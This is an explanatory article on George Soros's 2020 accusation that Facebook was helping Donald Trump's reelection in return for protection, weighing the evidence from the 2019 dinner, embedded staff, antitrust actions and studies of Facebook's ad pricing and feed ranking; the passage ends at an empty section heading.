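# George Soros's 2020 claim that Facebook was helping Donald Trump's reelection

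## What did Soros say about Facebook and Trump in early 2020?

In early 2020 the financier George Soros accused Facebook of helping President Donald Trump win reelection. In return, Soros said, Trump would protect the company from regulators and the media. Facebook denied the accusation, which Soros made at a dinner during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, on January 23, in a New York Times article on January 31, and in a letter to the Financial Times in mid-February.

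Soros, a Hungarian-born survivor of the Nazi occupation, made his fortune running a hedge fund. He gives much of it away through the Open Society Foundations, a grantmaking network that supports liberal causes, and has long backed Democratic politicians. Mark Zuckerberg was Facebook's founder and chief executive. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer from 2008 to 2022, ran the advertising business that made the company profitable.

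Soros made two claims without distinguishing them, from his first answer at Davos onward. The first is that Facebook was giving Trump electoral help in return for political protection. The second is that Facebook's products improved Trump's chances, whether or not anyone had agreed to it. Either claim could be true without the other. A social network could favor a candidate without any deal because his style of posting suits its software, and a deal could fail to change any votes.

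### The quarrel before 2020

By 2020, Soros had been attacking the big technology companies at the World Economic Forum for two years. Soros (2018), in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, devoted a large part of his speech of January 25, 2018 to what he called the IT monopolies, chiefly Facebook and Google. He said the two companies controlled over half of all internet advertising revenue and were exceptionally profitable largely because they avoided responsibility and payment for the content they carried. He compared social media companies with casinos that hook gamblers, and argued that people who lose control of their own attention are easy to manipulate. He thought such manipulation had already played a role in the 2016 election. He called the companies a "menace" and considered American regulators too weak to stand up to their political influence.

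Soros had already outlined the later accusation in that speech, warning that there "could be an alliance" between authoritarian states and data-rich technology companies. He expected to see it first in Russia and China, but called Trump's administration a "purely temporary phenomenon" that would be gone by 2020 at the latest. A year later, in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, Soros (2019) quoted his own warning, but the published text says the alliance "is emerging" rather than that there "could be" one. His subject in 2019 was China and the control that machine learning and artificial intelligence could give repressive governments. His main example was the planned social credit system, in which algorithms would rate citizens by the threat they posed to the one-party state. He did not name Facebook. In 2020 he applied the same idea, a ruler and a technology company serving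 each other, to an elected American president.

Days after the 2018 speech, Sandberg emailed Facebook staff to ask whether Soros stood to gain financially from attacking the company, according to Jewish News' *Facebook second-in-command made staff probe George Soros' financial interests*, which relayed a New York Times investigation. In particular, she wanted to know if he had shorted the stock (bet on its price falling). Facebook said in a statement carried by Fortune (2018) that this research "was already underway" when she wrote.

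Facebook also used Definers Public Affairs, an opposition-research firm founded by Republican operatives. Definers gave reporters public information about Soros's funding of American groups critical of Facebook and urged them to examine his links with the coalition Freedom from Facebook. The coalition's protesters had carried signs at a congressional hearing showing Zuckerberg and Sandberg as a two-headed octopus wrapped around the globe. Facebook dropped Definers when the New York Times exposed the work in November 2018. Fortune (2018) described an internal memo in which Facebook's outgoing policy chief, Elliot Schrage, took responsibility for hiring the firm.

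Critics said that singling out Soros fed an antisemitic story about Jewish control of the media. Sandberg, who is also Jewish, replied that nobody had intended this. Fortune (2018) reported that Tim Miller, who defended the firm's work on Twitter, called its document on the coalition's funding "entirely factual". The argument then moved to how much Sandberg had known. Patrick Gaspard, president of the Open Society Foundations, alleged that she "did not speak in good faith" about this. Stampler (2018), in *Facebook's Board Wrote Soros' Foundation A Letter Fully Supporting Sheryl Sandberg*, reported the directors' reply that her question about Soros's finances had been "entirely appropriate". By 2020, then, Soros had a grievance against the two executives he wanted removed, so his evidence should be checked with some care but not dismissed for that reason.

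### Section 230 and the candidate-ad exemption

Soros's complaint rested on a law and a company policy. The law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory statement on Facebook, the injured person can sue the user but generally cannot sue Facebook. A newspaper that prints a defamatory advertisement has no such protection. The word "publisher" therefore has legal significance in this dispute, and Soros used it deliberately.

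The policy is the candidate-ad exemption. Facebook relied on outside fact-checkers to help slow the spread of false news, but it did not send them politicians' posts or advertisements. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Facebook's vice president for global affairs, set out the rule in a September 2019 speech, *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* (Clegg, 2019). He said the policy had been "on the books for over a year", which places its adoption no later than September 2018. Much of the press nevertheless treated it as new. In October 2019, for instance, Vice wrote of Facebook's "recent decision" to let politicians lie in ads.

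The exemption had limits. If a politician shared a link, video or photo that fact-checkers had already debunked, Facebook said it would demote the post and reject the material in advertisements. Political ads still had to meet the company's advertising policies and its Community Standards, the general rules on what users may post. The exemption mostly covered new claims that politicians made in their own words. Under a separate rule for unpaid posts, Facebook would treat politicians' speech as newsworthy and generally leave it up even if it broke the content rules, unless the risk of harm outweighed the public interest in seeing it.

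Clegg argued that a private company should not referee political debate. He compared Facebook to the people who prepare a tennis court and leave the playing to others. Zuckerberg gave much the same reason in an October 2019 speech at Georgetown University, which Facebook summarized in *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019). He argued that in a democracy, people should decide what is credible, not technology companies, and said of the exemption, "We don't do this to help politicians". Some critics thought the real reason was money. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg still won't ban 'political' ads from Facebook* (2019), Zuckerberg responded on an earnings call and put politicians' ads at less than 0.5 percent of that year's revenue. A recent $5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, was more than ten times as much.

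Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, by contrast, announced on October 30, 2019 that the company would stop taking political and advocacy advertising worldwide. Axios' *Twitter to stop accepting all political ads on the platform globally* (2019) gave the starting date as November 22. In *Twitter to Stop Political Advertising*, Dorsey (2019) argued that political reach "should be earned, not bought" because people choose to follow or retweet an account, and payment removes that choice. Google kept political ads and did not fact-check them either, but it restricted the most precise targeting tools.

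Facebook did neither. In January 2020 its director of product management promised to improve the Ad Library, the company's public archive of political advertising, and to add a setting that would let users see fewer such ads (Leathern, 2020, *Expanded Transparency and More Controls for Political Ads*). Campaigns could still tailor messages to lists of individual voters, as The Nation Thailand's *Facebook won't limit political ad targeting or stop false claims* noted, and that was Facebook's policy when Soros arrived in Davos.

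### Davos, January 23

Soros's planned speech does not seem to have included the accusation. The excerpts from his prepared remarks in *George Soros In His Own Words* (Burton and Porzecanski, 2020) cover the American economy, relations with China, nationalism in India and Trump's character, but do not mention Facebook. In one line that leads toward the accusation, Soros wrote that Trump "will do practically anything to win re-election". He had come to announce a $1 billion commitment to a global university network.

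In the questions afterward, someone asked Soros whether Facebook was behaving more responsibly than it had during the 2016 campaign. "Not at all," he answered. He said Facebook had helped Trump get elected and he feared it would do so again. He also explained what Section 230 allowed the company to carry without liability. Burton (2020), in *George Soros to start $1 billion university to fight authoritarianism*, quoted him as saying that nothing was stopping Facebook and that he thought there was "a kind of informal mutual assistance operation or agreement developing" between Trump and the company. Soros said Facebook would work to reelect Trump, and Trump would work to protect Facebook.

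Soros worded the claim tentatively. He presented it as his opinion, described the arrangement as informal and still developing, and left open whether it was an "operation" or an "agreement". He named Facebook, the company, as Trump's partner. He gave no evidence that evening, according to a Bloomberg report that Daily Maverick carried. In the same report, a Facebook spokesman called the charge "just plain wrong".

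### The New York Times, January 31

Eight days later, Soros offered evidence in *Mark Zuckerberg Should Not Be in Control of Facebook* (2020). He repeated his Davos answer, quoted Facebook's denial, and replied with a different claim, that Trump and Zuckerberg "realize that their interests are aligned". He wrote that Trump's interest was in winning elections and Zuckerberg's was in making money.

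This is a weaker claim than saying there was an agreement, since two people whose interests coincide can help each other without communicating. But the charge was also more pointed, because it now concerned Zuckerberg personally. Soros did not withdraw the stronger claim, either. He wrote of a "special relationship" that seemed to have begun in 2016, and ended by reaffirming his accusation.

For that relationship he offered the following:

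- In 2016 Facebook provided the Trump campaign with embedded staff, employees who worked alongside the campaign to improve its advertising. Hillary Clinton's campaign declined the same offer.
- Brad Parscale, Trump's digital director in 2016 and his campaign manager for 2020, said that Facebook had helped Trump and given him the edge.
- Zuckerberg met Trump in the Oval Office on September 19, 2019. Soros conceded that "we don't know what was said".
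- In an interview at Davos on January 22, 2020, Trump recalled Zuckerberg telling him that he was "No. 1 in the world in Facebook". Trump seemed untroubled by the policy on fact-checking and said that Zuckerberg had "done a hell of a job".
- Facebook had recently hired what Soros called a right-wing figure to help manage its news tab.

The other points concern what the product does, so they bear on the claim about Facebook's effect. The Trump campaign had kept building on its data-driven 2016 operation, and Facebook was a key part of that work. The candidate-ad exemption had allowed false and incendiary statements, which Facebook's algorithms then displayed prominently if they scored well on popularity and engagement. The site's design tended to hide where inflammatory content came from, and the company did not adequately punish those who spread falsehoods or effectively warn those who saw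 them. New mobile app features, introduced within the previous year, let users pass on political attacks faster, at no cost to them, while Facebook earned revenue.

Soros also brought up Myanmar, where military personnel had used Facebook to incite the public against the Rohingya minority, some 700,000 of whom fled to Bangladesh. That example shows how much harm he believed the platform could do, but it has no bearing on Trump. The embedded staff count toward both claims because they put the company in contact with the campaign and may have given the campaign an advantage.

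Soros made two demands in the article. The first was that Facebook, which he called a publisher and not merely a neutral platform, "should be held accountable for the content that appears on its site". Taken literally, that means removing the protection of Section 230, though he did not propose a statute. Second, he wrote that Zuckerberg and Sandberg followed a single principle, maximizing profit whatever the consequences, and that "one way or another" they should not remain in control. He did not explain how they would be removed.

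### The Financial Times, mid-February

Soros's third statement was a reply to Zuckerberg, who had spent the weekend of February 15 arguing in Europe for more regulation of his own industry, first at the Munich Security Conference and then in the Financial Times. In *Big Tech Needs More Regulation*, Zuckerberg (2020) wrote that private companies should not make so many decisions alone where democratic values were at stake. As an example, he asked whether a nonprofit's ad about immigration during an election is political, and whether a company or a government should decide. He backed two bills against election interference, the Honest Ads Act and the Deter Act, and said that good regulation might hurt Facebook's business in the near term.

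Soros accused Mark Zuckerberg of "obfuscating the facts by piously arguing for government regulation". In his letter, Soros wrote that Zuckerberg "appears to be engaged in some kind of mutual assistance arrangement" with Trump. *Mark Zuckerberg and Trump have struck deal to help president get re-elected* (Lovett, 2020) reproduced most of the letter.

The best-supported date for Soros's letter is Tuesday, February 18, though it may have gone online the evening before. News outlets disagree about the day. Fox News gives Tuesday, The Daily Wire's *Leftist Billionaire Soros Wants Facebook CEO Zuckerberg Removed* gives Monday, and TheBlaze's *George Soros demands Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg be 'removed from control'* gives Sunday. Sunday is very unlikely because the letter cites Zuckerberg's article by Monday's date, February 17, although the article had gone online a day earlier. Fox Business'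 *Facebook needs Zuckerberg 'removed from control,' George Soros says* supports Tuesday, since it places the letter one day after Facebook released a white paper on regulation, which came out on Monday.

Over four weeks, Soros went from describing an agreement as "developing", to saying that interests "are aligned", to describing an "arrangement" in which Zuckerberg was already "engaged". The last claim was the firmest about timing, since Soros now described the arrangement as already existing. He still hedged it with "appears" and "some kind of", and he offered no new evidence.

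His demands, however, had become more concrete. He wrote that Facebook could stop accepting political advertising without waiting for any government, and keep the ban in place until after the elections on November 4 (the vote was actually on November 3). Zuckerberg had asked who decides what is political, and Soros answered that Facebook should refuse an ad when in doubt. He predicted that Facebook would not do this, so he repeated his call for the removal of Zuckerberg and Sandberg, adding that he also supported government regulation. The Next Web's *George Soros* (2020) mentioned the proposal alongside Twitter's ban, which had been in force for almost three months. Such a ban would also have applied to Trump's opponents, and the case for it did not depend on Zuckerberg having promised Trump anything.

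## Was there an arrangement between Zuckerberg and Trump?

No participant has confirmed a deal between Zuckerberg and Trump, and no document recording one has come to light. The most specific allegation appeared in a 2021 biography of Peter Thiel, a Facebook board member and major Trump donor, and it apparently reached the biographer through an unnamed confidant of Thiel's. Everything else is circumstantial. How much it proves depends on what sort of arrangement Soros meant:

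- **An explicit deal.** Each man promises something on condition that the other does too. Only a record of the promise, or testimony from someone who heard it, would establish this.
- **Tacit reciprocity.** Nobody promises anything, but each side does favors because it expects favors back. The sign would be conduct that depends on the other side's conduct. Facebook might drop a planned rule after hearing from the White House, for instance, and regulators might then ease off.
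- **Interests that merely coincide.** Each side would act the same way if it got nothing in return. A policy points this way if it predates the relationship, covers every candidate and suits the company anyway.

At Davos, Soros described an informal "mutual assistance operation or agreement", which would not require an explicit promise but would require at least a tacit exchange of help. He later wrote in the New York Times that Zuckerberg's and Trump's interests "are aligned", which could be true by coincidence. Evidence of matching interests therefore supports that statement, but not the accusation he reaffirmed at the end of the article.

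### The embedded staff and the 2016 campaign

Facebook did send employees to work in Trump's campaign offices. Brad Parscale described the practice in a 2017 *60 Minutes* interview, which CBS News published as *Facebook "embeds," Russia and the Trump campaign's secret weapon*. He said staff from Facebook, Google and Twitter came in several days a week, and that he had asked each company for "every, single secret button, click, technology you have". He wanted only people who supported Trump, and the companies could supply them because they already had separate Republican and Democratic teams. VICE News reported that Facebook and Twitter each sent two people and Google sent one, while three more from Microsoft worked mainly with the Republican National Committee.

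The communication scholars Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor studied the practice in *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication* and concluded that company representatives had served as "quasi-digital consultants" who shaped campaigns' strategy and content. Their findings followed in-depth interviews with 14 senior campaign staffers and company representatives, according to *Hashtag Politics*, an article in the University of North Carolina's Endeavors. They found that the companies wanted advertising revenue, publicity for their products, and relationships that would help their lobbying later. In BuzzFeed News' *Forget Russian Trolls. Facebook's Own Staff Helped Win The Election*, the two scholars explained that successful candidates later influence the regulation of these firms. They called the help a form of subsidy.

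The lobbying motive comes close to what Soros alleged, since a company does a favor for someone who may soon regulate it. But people in Clinton's campaign confirmed to CBS News that Facebook offered the favor to both sides. Facebook had also given similar help to Mitt Romney's Republican campaign in 2012 and to some commercial advertisers, according to Governing's *Facebook to Scale Back Political Campaign Embeds*. Clinton had a large digital staff, and Kreiss and McGregor thought Trump's small team probably gained more from the outside expertise. A larger benefit to Trump would matter for Facebook's effect on the election, but it would not show that the company preferred him.

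In September 2018, Facebook said it would stop sending employees to campaign offices, Voice of America reported. BusinessWorld's *Facebook to give less direct support in future electoral campaigns* described a smaller change, with fewer visits and less strategic advice but continued technical support and basic training. Either way, Facebook had cut back the practice sixteen months before Soros cited it as the start of a "special relationship".

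Parscale's praise of Facebook is also weaker evidence than Soros made it out to be. Parscale told CBS he had understood early that "Facebook was how Donald Trump was going to win", but he presented this as his own team's achievement. He said "very liberal people" had invented the platforms and never expected conservatives to use them so well. He had an obvious interest in that version because it made him look clever, but it doesn't describe a company trying to elect Trump. In Frontline's *Brad Parscale, Trump's 2020 Campaign Manager, Calls Facebook Ad Policy "A Gift"* (2018), he said that Facebook's new transparency measures for political ads would help him in 2020. Facebook had introduced those measures after discovering that Russian operatives had bought ads, so his approval doesn't show that the company designed them to help Trump.

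Soros could have cited a better source for his claim about 2016. On December 30, 2019, Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, wrote in an internal post that the company was responsible for Trump's election. The New York Times obtained the post in January 2020. Bosworth attributed Trump's win to "the single best digital ad campaign I've ever seen", as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *A Facebook Executive Said The Platform Is Responsible For Trump's Election*, rather than to Russian interference, misinformation or Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had gained unauthorized access to Facebook users' data. He wrote that Trump and Parscale "just used the tools we had", according to Axios' *Facebook executive argues digital ads got Trump elected* (2020).

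The post supports the claim that Facebook's products helped Trump in 2016, at least as a senior insider's opinion. It does not support the claim of an arrangement. Bosworth, a vice president, described himself as a liberal who felt tempted to use the company's tools for the outcome he wanted, but he argued that Facebook must never do so. His position does not establish what Zuckerberg did.

### The meetings of autumn 2019

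Soros linked Trump's boast about being number one on Facebook to the Oval Office meeting of September 19, 2019, but he may have picked the wrong meeting. In the American Presidency Project's transcript of the Davos interview, *Interview with Joe Kernen of CNBC's "Squawk Box" in Davos, Switzerland* (2020), Trump says only "I met him" and gives no date. About two weeks earlier, he had told the radio host Rush Limbaugh that Zuckerberg told him this at a dinner in October, BuzzFeed News reported.

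The ranking was wrong too, at least by number of followers. Business Insider India's *Here's how Donald Trump described Narendra Modi to a journalist* pointed out that the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo had the most, about 123 million, and that India's prime minister was also ahead of Trump. Zuckerberg may have had some other measure in mind, or Trump may have misremembered. Even if Zuckerberg did flatter Trump, that would not show he had promised him anything. Trump was content with Facebook's policy on political ads, but he had reason to be whether or not he had bargained for it.

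Facebook's hiring of a "right-wing figure" for its news tab adds little evidence of an arrangement. Soros did not name the person in his article or offer any evidence that Trump had asked for the appointment. Facebook had been courting conservatives since the spring of 2016, when the technology site Gizmodo reported allegations that the company's Trending Topics feature suppressed conservative news. Facebook could have hired a conservative as part of that effort, without any White House involvement.

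Soros did not mention the October dinner, although NBC News had revealed it on November 20, 2019. Euronews (2019) carried the NBC report, in which Facebook confirmed that Trump had hosted Zuckerberg and Thiel at the White House. A spokesperson said that Zuckerberg had accepted the invitation "as is normal for a CEO of a major U.S. company". The White House declined to comment. Neither side had disclosed the dinner for four weeks, which made it a more natural reason for suspicion than the September meeting.

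*What's Facebook's Deal With Donald Trump?*, a June 2020 New York Times column by Ben Smith, describes part of the dinner. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, had arranged it for October 22 at short notice, after learning that Zuckerberg would be in Washington for a congressional hearing. Melania Trump, Ivanka Trump and the spouses of Zuckerberg and Thiel also attended, and the president did most of the talking. Smith got these details from anonymous sources, none of whom described a bargain.

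The people who did speak on the record gave opinions. Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who had become a fierce critic, told Smith "I believe they have a deal", but thought it "probably implied rather than explicit". Jesse Lehrich, co-founder of the campaign group Accountable Tech, suggested that Zuckerberg and Trump had a tacit truce that suited them both. Neither McNamee nor Lehrich was on the guest list Smith reported. Smith himself doubted that anyone would make a secret deal with a president known for revealing secrets and breaking deals.

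The journalist Max Chafkin went further in *The Contrarian*, a biography of Thiel published in September 2021. In the passage reprinted in Truth or Fiction's *New Book Claims Zuckerberg Let Trump Lie to Avoid Federal Oversight*, Thiel tells a confidant that Zuckerberg and Kushner reached an understanding at the dinner. Facebook would keep exempting political speech from fact-checking, and the administration would refrain from heavy regulation. If true, this was an explicit deal, which is more than Soros had alleged. Thiel was at the dinner, so he could have known. But Chafkin never spoke to Thiel on the record, as The New Republic noted, so the claim rests on an unnamed person's account of what Thiel said.

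Facebook denied it. Company spokesman Andy Stone said the policy "was announced before this dinner ever took place", TheWrap reported, and he dated the exemption itself to September 2018. How well this rebuts Chafkin's account depends on which version of his text one reads. In the magazine excerpt quoted in The Week's *Zuckerberg denies quid pro quo with Trump*, Zuckerberg promises that Facebook "would avoid" fact-checking political speech, which sounds like a new concession. In the book, he promises that it would "continue to avoid" doing so, which Stone's dates do not contradict.

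A promise to keep the policy could have been valuable to Trump in October 2019. More than 250 Facebook employees had signed a letter against it, and Twitter announced its ban on political ads eight days after the dinner. But Zuckerberg had publicly defended the policy at Georgetown five days before the dinner, so he would have been offering Trump a decision he had already announced.

Zuckerberg and Kushner reportedly stayed in touch after the dinner. A news report quoted by Election Law Blog, again based on unnamed sources, said they sometimes discussed Facebook's policies over WhatsApp. It said Kushner had argued to Zuckerberg that some of the platforms' new rules on political content could hurt both Republican and Democratic campaigns. Such lobbying could be a channel for tacit reciprocity, but it would be evidence of reciprocity only if Facebook had changed a decision because of it, and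 nobody has shown that.

### Facebook's denials

Stone was also the spokesman who had called the Davos charge "just plain wrong". After the New York Times article, a spokesperson gave a longer statement, printed in Fox Business' *Facebook says Soros allegations 'wrong' after Zuckerberg criticism*. The spokesperson said the notion that Facebook was "aligned with any one political figure or party" ran "counter to our values and the facts". The company also pointed to its spending on safety and its work against foreign interference and misinformation, neither of which is evidence for or against an understanding between Zuckerberg and Trump.

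Zuckerberg answered in person in July 2020, when advertisers were boycotting Facebook over hate speech. "There's no deal of any kind," he said in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, calling the whole idea "pretty ridiculous". He gave several reasons:

- He talked to Trump "from time to time", as he had to President Obama and to political leaders around the world.
- He went to the dinner because he was in town and Trump was the president. He had also shared several meals with Obama and hosted him at Facebook's headquarters.
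- Under Trump the company had faced a $5 billion fine, antitrust investigations by multiple agencies, and an executive order against Section 230.
- He let politicians speak freely because he believed in a broad definition of free expression, including for people he disagreed with.

Zuckerberg had also told employees that he disagreed with Trump on immigration and climate change and objected to Trump's "divisive and inflammatory rhetoric". A White House official told Axios that Trump had always respected Zuckerberg's position on the First Amendment.

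The comparison with Obama is fair but limited, since it shows only that a chief executive can dine with a president without making a deal. Zuckerberg's opinions of Trump are irrelevant, because people can trade favors with politicians they dislike. Outsiders can check only one part of his defense, the administration's actions against Facebook.

### Did Trump protect Facebook?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed the $5 billion privacy penalty in July 2019, which it called one of the largest the US government had ever assessed for any violation. The settlement also required Facebook to restructure its handling of privacy from the board down. The penalty counts against Soros's suggestion that a special relationship began in 2016, but it is not evidence for or against a deal made in autumn 2019, because it came before both of the known meetings.

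Trump's executive order of May 2020 is harder to reconcile with the idea that he was protecting Facebook. The Washington Examiner's *'Mutual assistance operation'* quotes Soros's prediction at Davos that Trump would protect the company "so that this situation cannot be changed". Soros had just complained about Section 230, the law that Trump attacked four months later. Trump's quarrel was mainly with Twitter, which had attached fact-checking links to his posts about voting by mail, and Facebook may have been caught up in it. The order told federal agencies to seek a narrower reading of the law, which it could not repeal, and no new rule had followed by the time Trump left office.

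The evidence on antitrust is the most mixed. Smith noticed that Trump was softer on Facebook than on Amazon, Google, Twitter or Netflix. A person briefed on the Justice Department's work told him that its investigations of Google and Amazon were mature but its Facebook inquiry was "not real at all". If that was right, it is the strongest evidence of favorable treatment, though it comes from one anonymous source. However, the FTC was conducting its own investigation of Facebook.

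On December 9, 2020, the FTC and a coalition of 48 state and territorial attorneys general each sued Facebook, accusing it of maintaining an illegal monopoly, in particular by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC asked the court to undo those purchases. The commissioners voted 3–2 to sue, according to Axios' *FTC and states sue Facebook for illegally stifling competition* (2020). Joe Simons, the Republican chairman, joined the two Democrats, and the other two Republicans voted against the suit.

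If Trump had promised to protect Facebook from regulators, the FTC's suit against the company broke that promise. But the suit is weak evidence against an arrangement because it came five weeks after Trump lost the election, while the Justice Department sued Google two weeks before the election. Someone who believes in an arrangement can say that Trump protected Facebook only as long as he needed it. A simpler explanation is that the two agencies finished their investigations at different times. The FTC (2020) described its investigation as lengthy, so it must have been under way while Trump was still campaigning.

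The FTC lost at trial on November 18, 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta, as Facebook was now called, did not hold a monopoly in social networking. He found that it competes with YouTube and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Government's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). The FTC appealed in January 2026, and in October it was still urging the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The ruling doesn't show what Trump's motives were in 2020, because the suit could have been sincere even if the case was weak. Reuters's *FTC appeals ruling in Meta antitrust case over Instagram, WhatsApp deals* (Godoy, 2026) described the suit as part of a crackdown on Big Tech that Trump began in his first term.

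### Did Facebook keep helping Trump?

The strongest evidence of help is that Facebook announced in January 2020, between the dinner and the Davos speech, that it would not limit the targeting of political ads. The Trump campaign had complained about possible limits in November 2019. It had relied on Facebook for most of the $250 million it raised online in 2016, according to Fortune (2019). The decision gave the campaign what it wanted, which is consistent with Facebook returning a favor. But Facebook had reason to make the same choice without Trump, because other campaigns used the same tools and it was protecting its own advertising product.

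Facebook also refused Joe Biden's 2019 request to take down a Trump ad containing false accusations about him. The Tech Transparency Project's *Derailing Democracy* identified the executive who turned him down as Katie Harbath, a former Republican operative who had overseen Facebook's work with the 2016 campaigns. Although her background invites suspicion, the candidate-ad exemption already covered the ad and would also have allowed Biden to run false ads about Trump.

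In late May 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump posted that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter hid the post behind a warning. Facebook left it up, and Zuckerberg defended that decision against heavy criticism. According to Smith, Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that he personally objected to the words.

Facebook did act against Trump at other times. By Axios' count, it removed his ads or posts at least five times between 2018 and July 2020, for reasons including copyright violations and ads "targeting personal attributes". In June it pulled a Trump ad showing a red triangle, which the Nazis used to mark political prisoners. The campaign replied that the triangle was an antifa emblem, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Has 'No Deal' With Trump, Zuckerberg Says*. In July Facebook began adding labels with voting information to Trump's posts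 about the election. In August it removed a video in which he said children were almost immune to COVID-19, and in October it removed a post comparing the disease to flu.

That autumn Facebook also stopped accepting new political ads in the week before the election, though campaigns could keep running old ones, and it paused all political ads in the United States after the polls closed. These restrictions fell well short of the ban Soros had demanded in February, but they limited Trump's campaign in its last days, when he was behind in the polls. They also applied to Biden's campaign, so they were not a punishment of Trump, and the earlier, looser rules had not been a favor to him either.

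All of this would be surprising from a company committed to reelecting Trump, but less so from one engaged in a tacit exchange of favors with him. Smith reported in June that Washington insiders expected Trump to lose, and that Facebook's political team knew it was "badly out of position" for a Democratic administration. The company had become eager to show its independence. People involved in its political strategy described an internal debate over how to weigh Republican control of the agencies against the greater long-term threat of regulation by Democrats. A company that calculates this way may well do favors for whoever holds power, and stop when power is about to change hands. It may also enforce its rules more strictly because its employees and advertisers are angry, as Facebook's were that summer.

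On January 7, 2021, the day after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook was suspending Trump indefinitely. Trump had thirteen days left in office and could no longer do much to help or hurt the company. Facebook would have had good reason to drop him by then even if there had been a deal, so the suspension is weak evidence about whether the two men had one a year earlier.

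## Did Facebook's feed and political advertising help Trump in 2020?

Facebook may have helped Trump slightly in 2020, but its political ads probably made little difference in the last weeks of the campaign. In the most direct test, people who left Facebook before the election were slightly less likely to vote for Trump than people who stayed, though the result narrowly missed the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Mostly the same team also tested removing only political ads and detected no effect on votes.

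### How the feed ranks posts

Soros's complaint that Facebook's algorithms promoted incendiary statements was about engagement-based ranking. When someone opens Facebook, the software collects the posts that person could see, many of them from friends, groups and pages. For each post, a machine-learning model trained on past behavior estimates how likely the person is to click, comment or share. The software combines those estimates into a score, giving some reactions more weight than others, and puts the highest-scoring posts near the top.

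In an invented example, a click is worth one point and a comment is worth five. A calm post with a 10 percent chance of a click and a 1 percent chance of a comment scores 0.15. An angry post with the same chance of a click but a 6 percent chance of a comment scores 0.40, so the feed shows it first. More people then see the angry post, an effect called algorithmic amplification, and their comments can raise its score for other users.

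This score does not depend on whether a post is true or whom it favors. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, an essay that questions how much blame social media deserves, accepts that prioritizing engagement over accuracy can amplify sensational material. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein, quoted in the newsletter *Don’t Feed It*, pointed out that people engage with posts that anger them as well as posts they agree with, and that platforms misread both as "a kind of desire for more".

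This could favor a candidate who provokes people, as Trump did, because an opponent's furious comment can help a Trump post reach more people, just as a supporter's praise can. But the extra reach doesn't necessarily bring extra votes, since some of it goes to people who would never vote for him.

### How Facebook selects and prices ads

Facebook sells ads by auction. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) explains and tests the process. A campaign chooses an audience, a goal (such as clicks, or reaching as many people as possible) and a budget. Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, its software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user, usually setting the bids for the advertisers.

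Facebook chooses which ad to show by weighing each advertiser's bid, its estimate of how likely the user is to respond, and a measure of the ad's quality based partly on whether people hide it, so the highest bid doesn't always win. The company told advertisers that it subsidizes relevant ads, which therefore "often cost less and see more results". A campaign can therefore pay less for an ad that provokes a response, or to reach people who already agree with it.

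Ali and colleagues spent over $13,000 on political ads in 2019 to measure this. They ran ads for Trump and for Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator then seeking the Democratic nomination, with identical targeting and budgets. Facebook tells advertisers where an ad's viewers live but not which party they support. The researchers uploaded lists of registered Democrats from one half of North Carolina's media markets and registered Republicans from the other half, so they could tell a viewer's party from where the viewer lived.

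Democrats made up over 65 percent of the people who saw the Democratic ads, under 40 percent of those who saw the Republican ads, and 47 percent of those who saw neutral ones. For a conservative audience, the Sanders ad cost $15.39 per thousand views and the Trump ad $10.98. On the first day, Facebook showed the Sanders ad to 4,772 people and the Trump ad to 7,588. The Sanders ad had the advantage when the audience was liberal.

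In another test, the researchers showed users identical ads but served Facebook's software a different candidate's website behind each link. The skew persisted, so Facebook was predicting who an ad would suit at least partly from its content, before anyone reacted to it. The skew did not appear when the researchers targeted lists of campaign donors. The results also covered only the researchers' own small ad purchases, and the effect was strongest for small budgets.

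This system rewards campaigns of any party for advertising to their own supporters. It would have favored Trump only if his campaign did more of that than Biden's, or wrote ads that drew more reactions. Evidence from Germany hints at the second possibility. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that populist parties got more reach per euro than their rivals in the 2021 election.

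### Did Trump pay less than Biden?

Trump paid less than Biden for Facebook ads during part of the campaign. The Markup's *Facebook Charged Biden a Higher Price Than Trump for Campaign Ads* (2020) compared the two campaigns' ads from July 1 to October 13 and found that Biden paid nearly $2.50 more per thousand views on average. In ads aimed mainly at swing states in July and August, Biden paid $34.34 per thousand views and Trump paid $16.55. The Markup estimated that Biden had spent over $8 million more than he would have at Trump's average price. That is about 5 percent of the $175 million the two campaigns had spent on Facebook that year, according to The Markup's *How We Analyzed the Cost of Trump’s and Biden’s Campaign Ads* (2020).

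The swing-state gap closed in September, and in October Biden paid slightly less than Trump. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues, 2022) covers the last two months of the campaign and adjusts for the state, age and gender of the people who saw each ad. It found that Trump's ads cost more per view than Biden's on Facebook, and less on Google. The two analyses don't necessarily conflict, because Trump's clearest price advantage came in July and August, before the period the 2022 study covers, and only that study adjusts for who saw the ads.

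A Facebook spokesman told The Markup that all advertisers compete in the same auction and that prices vary with their targeting and bidding. Outsiders couldn't check how much of the price gap this explained, because Facebook published who saw an ad but not whom the campaign had targeted. After the 2016 election, officials from both campaigns had also said that Trump paid less for ads than Clinton. But Axios' *Facebook* (2018) reported company data showing that he had paid slightly more than she did on most days of the general election.

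Facebook also enforced its ad rules inconsistently. It removed 1.2 percent of the political ads that Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues examined, but it left identical copies running for about half of the designs it acted against. This supports Soros's complaint about weak enforcement, but it does not show that the errors favored Trump.

### Six weeks without political ads

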